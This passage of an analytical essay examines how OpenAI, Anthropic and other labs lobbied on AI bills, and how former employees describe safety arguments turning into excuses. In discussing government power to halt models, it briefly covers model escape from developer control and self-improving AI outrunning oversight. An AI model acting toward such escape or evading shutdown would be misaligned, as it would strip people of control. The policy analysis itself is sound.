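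| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | None, since it removed rules | The states | OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for preemption; Anthropic lobbied against the ban | Supporters: conflicting state rules, China. Anthropic: nothing would replace the state laws |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Very little | The largest developers | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked to satisfy it through federal or European arrangements | OpenAI: duplication, America's lead. Anthropic: Congress was too slow |
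| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | None, since it reduced liability | All frontier developers | OpenAI backed it; Anthropic opposed it | OpenAI: consistent rules. Anthropic: accountability |
| Massachusetts evaluation bill (2026) | Depends on whether a model must pass | Large developers | Anthropic backed it; Google and OpenAI opposed it | Opponents' reasons unclear |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill (2026) | Seldom any | The largest developers | Anthropic circulated it in Congress | Preventing abuse of the power to block; winning votes |

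### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so. The bill would have applied to any company that offered such a model in California, wherever it was based.

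In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. He wanted federal rules instead, partly to protect America's lead in AI. The point about engineers was weak, because a company couldn't escape the bill by moving to Texas. Kwon did not claim that a less careful American company would overtake OpenAI, and that would have been hard to argue, since the bill would also have applied to Google, Meta and Anthropic. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's testimony the year before, when he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which would have constrained the company more than SB 1047.

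In its first letter, in July 2024, Anthropic asked for large changes to the bill, including dropping a proposed new regulator and leaving the content of safety plans to the companies. It also asked that the state not act before harm occurred unless a company had no safety plan, lied about its plan or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The legislature adopted several of these suggestions. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

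The letters show that Anthropic weakened a bill and then gave it lukewarm support because of concerns about its drafting. Anthropic reasonably feared that a young field would get the wrong rules, but the changes it asked for also removed the parts of the bill most likely to interrupt its own work.

Musk said that California should probably pass the bill, which would have covered xAI. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have enjoyed taking the opposite side, but he still supported a rule that could have delayed his own company while it was trying to catch up.

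### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress often overrides state laws with a national rule, but this bill would have put nothing in their place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes this as almost unprecedented and more than many of the big companies had asked for.

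In their submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI proposed a national framework that was "purely voluntary", while Google wanted a unified one focused on national security. TechNet, a trade group, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, though Anthropic's own submission didn't mention overriding state laws.

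Anthropic then lobbied members of Congress to vote against the ban. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that this angered White House staff, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. In the New York Times, Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because it would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they tested their models and reduced the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did much of this voluntarily, but he argued that they might lose the incentive to continue as models grew more powerful.

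Here Anthropic, which believes in the "better us" argument, opposed a measure that would have freed it from regulation, and offended an administration that could hurt it in many ways. A cynic can reply that the stand added little to Anthropic's compliance burden, because the company already published most of what a transparency law would require, and that it improved the company's reputation. Both may be true. But if Anthropic had simply wanted as few constraints as possible, it could have stayed silent, as Microsoft did on preemption in its own submission.

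Supporters of the ban relied on the national version of the argument. American Edge, a lobbying group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, ran advertisements in which a manufacturer warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz's committee mentioned beating China in the title of its factsheet. Obsolete objects that China regulates AI more strictly than America does and has narrowed the gap anyway. Its example is that Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams, but that only restricts use and would hardly slow research. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

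Amodei used some of the same language about the Chinese threat to support a rule. He wrote that the government should ensure that America could "make rapid progress, beat China and build A.I. that is safe", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He argued that transparency would serve all three aims.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

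Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks earlier. Amodei said that Congress had been unable to keep up with the technology and that the bill's financial threshold kept it from stifling start-ups, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports his claim that Anthropic withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest laboratories. This counts against the charge that the company wanted the law to burden smaller competitors, as does its later federal framework. David Sacks had objected that the computing threshold Anthropic wanted would catch start-ups. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that, in addition to the computing threshold, the published framework requires a developer to have yearly AI revenue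 above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, and few start-ups have either.

In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing centre. It did not ask him to reject SB 53 outright. It warned against a patchwork of state rules and argued that America would have struggled to win the space race if California had tied up its aerospace industry in regulation. That comparison looks overblown given Scott Alexander's estimate that laws of this kind would take days off America's lead, and avoiding duplicate paperwork was a better reason for OpenAI's request.

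Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and that supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous at the time. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the campaign group Encode AI, says Anthropic was afterwards the first developer to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding commitments on how it uses models internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility.

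### Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois SB 3444 would have protected a frontier developer from liability for the worst harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, as long as the developer had published its safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill as a step towards consistent national rules. Anthropic opposed it, saying that a transparency law should not excuse companies from responsibility.

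The "better us" argument can't justify OpenAI's position, because the liability protection also covered its most careless competitor. A company that thinks its rivals are reckless should want them to worry about being sued. Anthropic's position went more against a developer's own interests, and Amodei kept to it in his November principles.

The Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations three times a year also divided the companies. Anthropic accepted this recurring burden, while two of its main competitors, Google and OpenAI, opposed it. Since the proposal would bind all large developers, none of them could object that it would help a less careful American rival take the lead. Google and OpenAI may have had good practical reasons for their opposition, such as a shortage of qualified evaluators. Their opposition alone doesn't reveal their reasons, so this case isn't evidence for or against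 the idea that companies use "better us" to resist rules.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the companies had a chance to shape a rule that would apply to all of them. On 15 September, at a conference in San Francisco, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would pace their technology safely without regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the July petition that Altman had helped to word, whose signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone. If that is true, companies can pace their technology only by agreeing to do it together.

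Two weeks later Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies had no competitive reason to refuse, because their main American rivals were also signing, but the accord didn't limit how fast any of them could develop AI.

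Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO warns AI needs safeguards after Trump meeting* reports that after the meeting Amodei quoted the president's line that "whoever wins AI, wins", and added that America could "win safely if we do this right". According to a list of complaints that Calvin published in October, Anthropic also commented that "you can't do safety from second place". This is the crudest form of the "better us" argument, and it contradicts Amodei's November claim that a company can still influence its rivals when it isn't first. He has conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. The remark accompanied an agreement Anthropic had signed rather than opposition to a rule, but it suggests that the company readily uses the argument when it talks about policy.

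### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft law on frontier AI. The full text soon leaked. Its thresholds and its treatment of the states angered supporters of regulation more than anything Anthropic had done on earlier bills.

Anthropic's draft bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Department of Commerce about serious incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that companies could pay the evaluators directly, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found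 an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it.

Several conditions then had to hold before the government could stop a model:

- A catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent, meaning damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.
- The risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- The Department of Commerce asked for the order, since the draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model.
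- A federal judge in Washington, D.C., agreed.

Calvin found further hurdles in the text. The department would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to the department's judgement. The court would have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model running. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

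Part of his reason is that the draft would preempt state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and of New York's RAISE Act. Calvin thinks some of its wording would also stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. According to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI are already asking for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

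Anthropic's earlier statements made the preemption harder to defend. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Anthropic's statement from the same month that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that under the framework, Congress should override state law only with measures at least as strong as the framework's. He thought the draft failed this test and was weaker than existing state law in places.

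Critics also compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had introduced in the summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's version "pretty reasonable" and credited the company with proposing a bill at all, which he said its competitors had not done. He liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information but found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on rulemaking, the power of an agency to write new requirements as the technology changes. Anthropic's draft left almost no room for such updates, although the company had argued when it endorsed SB 53 a year earlier that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed".

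Bullock also noted that the government would register the evaluators but not license them. Evaluators who depend on developers for business could then compete by being undemanding. He asked whether Anthropic, which presumably trusted itself to choose a good evaluator, trusted OpenAI to do the same. A company that believed its rivals were careless would have good reason to close this gap, so the omission is odd in a bill by a company that uses the "better us" argument.

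### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that weekend. He said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its June ideas written as a bill. The text didn't include everything Anthropic hoped for, partly because Amodei's proposals on pacing were too new to turn into legal language.

He said that preemption should be narrow and that Congress should override the states only with a very strong federal standard. He explained that some members of Congress would reject any bill that didn't limit regulation in some way. He promised to change the wording so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer is able to shut down its models. The promise about evaluators removed a contradiction, since the draft would have overridden the kind of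 state rules that Anthropic supported in Massachusetts.

Cimino said that the power to block a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to existing law on urgent dangers at work and from chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law an official can get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that the government should be able to stop an AI model first and argue afterwards.

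Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by saying that they came from California law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but there they define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for and assess in advance. Anthropic's draft adds the word "imminent" and uses them to define when the government may intervene. A company ought to plan for a disaster long before it is imminent, so a threshold that works for planning can be far too high for intervention. Mowshowitz notes that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the draft's threshold.

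The condition works especially badly for AI that improves itself. A model that helps to build a much more dangerous successor may pose no imminent danger, and by the time the successor does, it may be too late to stop it. Yet self-improvement was Amodei's greatest worry in the essay he had published a month before. Cimino could point to one real improvement here, because the draft let a court halt a model's use inside the company as well as its release. Mowshowitz, who called the bill unacceptable overall, acknowledged that earlier proposals had lacked this.

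Anthropic had an unusual reason to fear an unrestricted emergency power. The Pentagon had blacklisted it in a dispute over military use of its models, and export controls had forced it to suspend its best models in June. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded, unhappily, that the company was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. Bullock, more charitably, said that someone who took safety seriously might still weaken the power for fear that a president would use it against a company he disliked.

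That reason is different from "better us", but it can lead back to that argument. A power to stop any developer is a common rule only if the government uses it even-handedly. In the earlier invented example, a common rule reduced the total risk if the careful company kept more than a 12.5% chance of leading. That threshold rises to 30% if the government is as likely to restrain that company alone as to restrain both. Distrust of the regulator is therefore a legitimate objection for a company in Anthropic's position. A narrower remedy would have been to require equal treatment and quick court review after a suspension. If Cimino is right that the draft left export controls untouched, it wouldn't have prevented a repeat of June.

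Calvin wrote on 19 October that Anthropic still wasn't addressing the main criticism. Amodei replied at length two days later. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, including its support for SB 53 and its delay in releasing Mythos. He also repeated that Anthropic's strategy of pushing rivals to improve depends on being at the frontier. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but argued that a company making many decisions should expect some mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees that the listed decisions were costly, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

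### The principles of 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his five principles for legislation. They differ from the draft on nearly every disputed point:

| Question | Draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| When may the government block a model? | When it poses an imminent risk of catastrophe above the thresholds | When it poses an unacceptable risk, or lacks the safeguards its capabilities call for |
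| Who decides? | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | The authorities, under a clear procedure |
| How do outsiders check the company? | Registered evaluators review it regularly | Testing and audits, plus embedded evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Is there a limit on speed? | No | A wait of about 60–90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors, which the agency could extend |
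| What happens to state law? | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states may go further in most areas |
| What happens to liability? | State common law on liability remains | Existing liability remains, and obeying the rules is no defence |

The additions are easy to explain, since Cimino had said in October that Anthropic was still working on evaluators and on ways to adjust the industry's pace. The changes on blocking and preemption look more like reversals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in June that the government should block or reverse a model's release if it did not meet high safety standards. The principles in his November essay return to roughly that position. The text his lobbyists gave to Congress between the two essays was weaker than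 either.

There are innocent explanations. A company may write down what it thinks can pass, and in October Republicans still controlled Congress. By 30 November Democrats had won both houses, and a stronger law had become more plausible. Anthropic had also just heard from many of the people whose good opinion it most wants. But Mowshowitz makes a strong objection to the first explanation. A company that circulates a bill is making its opening request, and negotiators usually ask for more than they expect to get. If Anthropic wanted the stronger rules, it began by making most of the concessions itself.

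Bullock thought the November essay was very good, but it did not persuade him. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says Anthropic has supported exactly one federal bill, which attempted none of the sensible things in the essay. He finds it implausible that Anthropic wrote such a bill by accident, and predicts it will keep opposing strong federal and state legislation. Amodei has promised to make passing the principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic endorses it.

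The companies' positions on particular bills would be a good test, because the principles are still an outline. Most of the particular bills Amodei has asked Congress to pass would hold back China. thezvi lists three in the November essay: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Anthropic can support those without slowing itself down.

Other critics think even the principles are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that regulators who can't reliably judge a model's dangers would end up approving risky development. Both objections concern how well the rules would work, and neither suggests that Amodei opposes rules.

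In June 2026 OpenAI also proposed a stronger federal centre to evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan lists obligations as if they were independent, when later ones depend on earlier steps that OpenAI doesn't mention. A company can ask for such a plan with little chance of having to meet its requirements soon. The same is true of Amodei's outline until somebody turns it into a bill.

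### Money spent on influence

Both companies have been spending more to influence Congress. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, relaying The Verge's report on federal filings, gives these totals for July to September 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $2.1 million |
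| OpenAI | $1.5 million |

All four lobbying totals were company records. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million. Anthropic spent only slightly more than $1 million in its largest quarter of 2025, though Mother Jones reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Much of what an AI company wants from government has nothing to do with safety. Anthropic, for example, also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies favourable to data centres.

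The filings list the subjects that lobbyists raised but not their arguments, so readers can't tell whether a lobbyist told a senator's staff that a bill would hand the lead to someone worse. OpenAI's list includes oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such protection might help rivals coordinate a slowdown, since competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law. Anthropic's list includes export controls and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity.

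Much larger sums go into elections, where it is easier to tell which side a donor supports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million of their own money in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws. In November 2026, he joined others in asking for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta put $65 million into politics for the midterms and then took back $25 million.

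### How often the companies used the argument

The argument that regulation would weaken America's lead in AI appeared three times, in OpenAI's letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 and in the campaign for preemption. Each time it accompanied a complaint about conflicting state rules, with no estimate of how much the lead would shrink. None of the opposition described here openly relied on the claim that a rule would let a less careful American company take the lead. That claim would have failed anyway, because each state bill covered every large developer that did business in that state.

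The companies' positions also don't fit the thesis. If believing "better us" led companies to oppose regulation, Anthropic should have opposed it most, because it has argued for that belief at the greatest length. Instead, Anthropic opposed the moratorium and the Illinois liability shield, endorsed SB 53 and backed the Massachusetts bill. Meta, whose leader mostly worries about something else, was among the firmest opponents of state rules. With so few companies, this is only weak evidence against the simple claim that the belief causes the opposition, and Anthropic's safety-minded staff may explain its record better than its theory does.

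Anthropic has most firmly supported rules that would take some staff time and cause it some embarrassment. When a rule could have stopped its work, in 2024 and again in its own draft, it asked the government to wait until catastrophe was imminent. Its reasons were bad drafting in the first case and the risk of abuse of power in the second. Either reason could be honest, and its consistency over two years suggests a settled view rather than an excuse invented for the occasion. The attack on Hugging Face changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI, but had not yet changed the condition his company proposed for stopping a model.

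## Accounts by former employees

When a company writes to a governor about a bill, it gives the reasons it has chosen to make public. Its employees hear other reasons at work, and some have described them after leaving. If a safety argument gradually became an excuse inside these companies, those employees were well placed to notice.

Few of the best-known leavers say that it did. Most complained mainly of something else:

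| Person | Work | Left | Main complaint | Describes rationalization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan Vendrov | Anthropic, junior role | Spring 2023 | The work didn't match the mission | Not by that name |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, alignment research | February 2024 | OpenAI wouldn't handle AGI responsibly; poor security | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance research | April 2024 | OpenAI wouldn't handle AGI responsibly | Yes, in a sentence |
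| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-head of superintelligence safety | May 2024 | Products came before safety; too little computing power | No |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, policy research | October 2024 | Limits on publishing; wanted independence | Admits to some bias |
| Richard Ngo | DeepMind, then OpenAI | November 2024 | Harder to trust that his work helped the world | Yes, at length, in 2026 |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety research | November 2024 | A race that makes every lab speed up | No |
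| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Hints at it |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic, pre-training | September 2026 | A reckless race to superintelligence | Partly |

### Complaints about OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research, led by Leike and Sutskever, on controlling superintelligence. When Leike resigned the following May, he wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. His account counts against OpenAI's claim to be a careful developer, but he wasn't rejecting the "better us" argument. He joined Anthropic within two weeks, so he may only have changed his mind about which company the argument supports.

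Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. He said security flaws would for long periods have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He thought pressure to hurry affected the whole industry, and he asked for legislation.

Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, gave a similar explanation in January 2025. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and wrote that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. He was describing bad incentives rather than self-deception, so in his account people at the labs may understand their situation perfectly well.

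When Brundage left OpenAI after six years, he was its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left partly because the company's limits on publishing had become too tight, and partly to be less biased, as he was sure that some bias had crept into his analysis despite his efforts to be impartial. This is a rare admission from someone who did policy work for a frontier developer, though he didn't say which of his judgements he had in mind.

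Five months later, Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting history. The company had published an account of its approach to safety that treated the slow release of GPT-2, which he had worked on, as a product of outdated thinking. He also objected that OpenAI seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would act, and would otherwise keep releasing models. The same objection applies to Anthropic's draft bill, which uses a test of imminent catastrophe.

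Only Kokotajlo used the word "rationalizing" at the time. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. In his farewell message he wrote that neither the world nor OpenAI was ready, and that he feared "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalizing our actions". He didn't say which arguments he meant.

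In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to California's leaders about OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. They complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI replied that they had misrepresented its position. Both men had left the company before it took that position, so they couldn't say how the inconsistency came about.

### Complaints about Anthropic

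*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov 2026) covers October 2022 to May 2023, when Anthropic was small and began selling Claude. Vendrov recalls telling a co-founder that the government would do nothing about AI until it was too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov says that in retrospect this was when he decided to join the company.

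According to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, a former Anthropic employee had doubts within weeks. He felt that the company was prioritizing commercial uses, such as automating customer support, which would fund bigger models and more research. His instinct was that this wasn't what mattered, but he said "the arguments are very persuasive, I can't win any of the arguments". He decided to work harder and find better evidence, and resigned some months later.

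Vendrov's colleagues may have been right, since a company needs income to study expensive models. But each step in their reasoning can be plausible even if the resulting work differs little from what any other software company does. A junior employee who doubts the whole chain of reasoning will lose an argument about each step. Vendrov also describes leaders who could be open to criticism, and a co-founder who complained when the company served sushi, on the grounds that they weren't there to get rich.

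Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 became famous for saying that "the world is in peril", which he attributed to AI and many other crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He resigned about two weeks before Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, but he didn't mention that policy or any other decision. His letter is equally compatible with rationalization and with the ordinary compromises of a fast-growing company.

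A former employee who left in 2026 anonymously described to the Washington Post a pervasive belief at Anthropic that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI*, 2026). If that description is accurate, people at the company had stopped checking whether it was careful and were using the assumption that it was as a justification for acquiring power. This is one person's summary of what colleagues thought, and Anthropic's staff might put it differently.

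Coxon, a British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pre-training, gives the fullest account of the "better us" argument in practice. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that a friend had tried to talk him out of this work because it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, hoping it would focus more on safety. He resigned on 8 September, after four months.

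He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). He called this a hubristic gamble that a private company should not take. He also asked researchers whether they should put their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a Turkish version of his statement (Yeniçağ, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*).

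In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. There is some independent support for the claim about OpenAI. The Information spoke to Anthropic's investors and to current and former staff for a report that 凤凰网 translated. The translation, *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), says Amodei had long worried that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI. Some colleagues joked that he had a derangement syndrome about Altman. Amodei may have had good reasons to worry, since he had worked with Altman for years.

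Exaggerating a rival's carelessness makes slowing down look worse than it is. In the invented example with two developers, the careful company's risk is 10%, and it can cut this to 8% by slowing down unilaterally. If its rival's risk is 12%, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the company keeps at least a 25% chance of leading. If it wrongly puts the rival's risk at 20%, it will think it needs about a 42% chance of leading.

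Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to later. According to TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje*, he also said that people in the industry would like an international body to impose a reasonable pace, but feel they must hurry because others would be faster and less safe. On this account, the "better us than them" argument leads people to keep racing but not to oppose a common rule.

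### How a safety reason could become an excuse

Richard Ngo offers the most detailed theory of how self-serving reasoning spread through the companies. He joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its AGI safety team, and moved to OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that research done in the name of safety helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic build more capable AI.

He begins his explanation with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if someone acted differently. Safety researchers wanted each project to improve safety more than it sped up AI, and to judge this they had to compare the world with the project to the world without it. Either world could develop in many ways, and nobody can observe the one that didn't happen. Someone who wants a project to be worthwhile, because it brings money, prestige or a sense of mattering, can therefore dwell on the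 possibilities that favour it. Kunda's account of wishful belief also predicts that bias is greatest when evidence is this ambiguous.

Ngo thinks colleagues could have corrected such mistakes but were too charitable and too afraid of criticizing powerful people. He calls the result "pessimization", in which people bring about the opposite of what they say they want.

Ngo's main example is the chatbot. Researchers at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a step towards supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. The technique also made language models much more useful. OpenAI reported that people preferred a small model trained this way to a model over a hundred times larger that wasn't. Ngo remembers OpenAI co-founder John Schulman presenting WebGPT, a model that could search the web, as a safety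 project on the grounds that looking things up would make models more honest. Several safety-minded researchers, including Saunders, joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web.

Much the same happened at DeepMind after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously. He helped start the company's first large language model in 2020, then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, anyone at OpenAI who said another lab would soon do the same could have pointed to Sparrow or the unreleased Claude. But safety-minded researchers had built those systems too, and Ngo says they also justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. Each group could be right about the others, but together they created the competition they all cited.

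Ngo says he doesn't remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, though he expects they reasoned this way. He also has no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so he relies on its published papers. For much of the earlier history, he draws on books by Sebastian Mallaby and Karen Hao.

Ngo heard Altman argue in person, in 2022 or 2023, for developing AI quickly while chips were scarce. He accepted this until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would end the scarcity. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The plan does contradict the argument, but that doesn't prove Altman lied. He may have changed his mind, or he may have held both views without comparing them, which is how motivated reasoning usually works.

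Ngo found the same pattern in the wider field. One person argued for speeding up algorithms, another for more investment, and another for making the public aware of what AI could do. Each assumed that something else would limit the pace of progress, but if all of them succeeded, nothing would be left to limit it.

Some of Ngo's other inferences are weaker. He argues that researchers who called language models safer than reinforcement learning can't have meant it, because they later applied reinforcement learning to language models. But they could have thought that a little reinforcement learning guided by human ratings was far less dangerous than using it to train an agent from scratch. He also withdrew his claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with scale, after readers sent him contrary evidence. Paul Christiano, who led much of the research on human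 feedback, maintains that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply on the same forum, argues that most of the failures Ngo has in mind have ordinary causes and don't require a special tendency to produce the opposite of one's aims.

Ngo's account of himself is the best first-hand evidence in the essay. He says he joined OpenAI largely for its prestige, and he recalls flinching from the thought that Altman's claims might be untrue. While preparing the essay, he discovered that he had once downvoted a post criticizing the community's silence about AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. These admissions are unflattering, which makes them more credible, but they also support his thesis.

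### People who stay, join or still defend the labs

Some former employees still think working at a leading lab can be right. Brundage wrote in his farewell post that it was among the most useful things many people could do. Irving, who has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, says safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. In a statement that Ngo quotes, Irving accepts many of the arguments for doing it anyway, but says they were "uneasy to live in day to day". This isn't quite a recantation, since a person can feel uneasy about a sound argument.

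In November 2025, by contrast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a post explaining why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

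Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought his own work there would do good. He guessed that the company's existence was good overall, but treated this as a separate and very difficult question. The older chemist in Bernard Williams's example offered George similar reasoning, to which Glover's reply is that taking such a job also lends it respectability. Carlsmith discussed that drawback and the danger that the company would distort his views. He said he felt lucky to have published many of them before he joined. Readers can compare those with what he writes now, which is a better safeguard than his promise to be careful.

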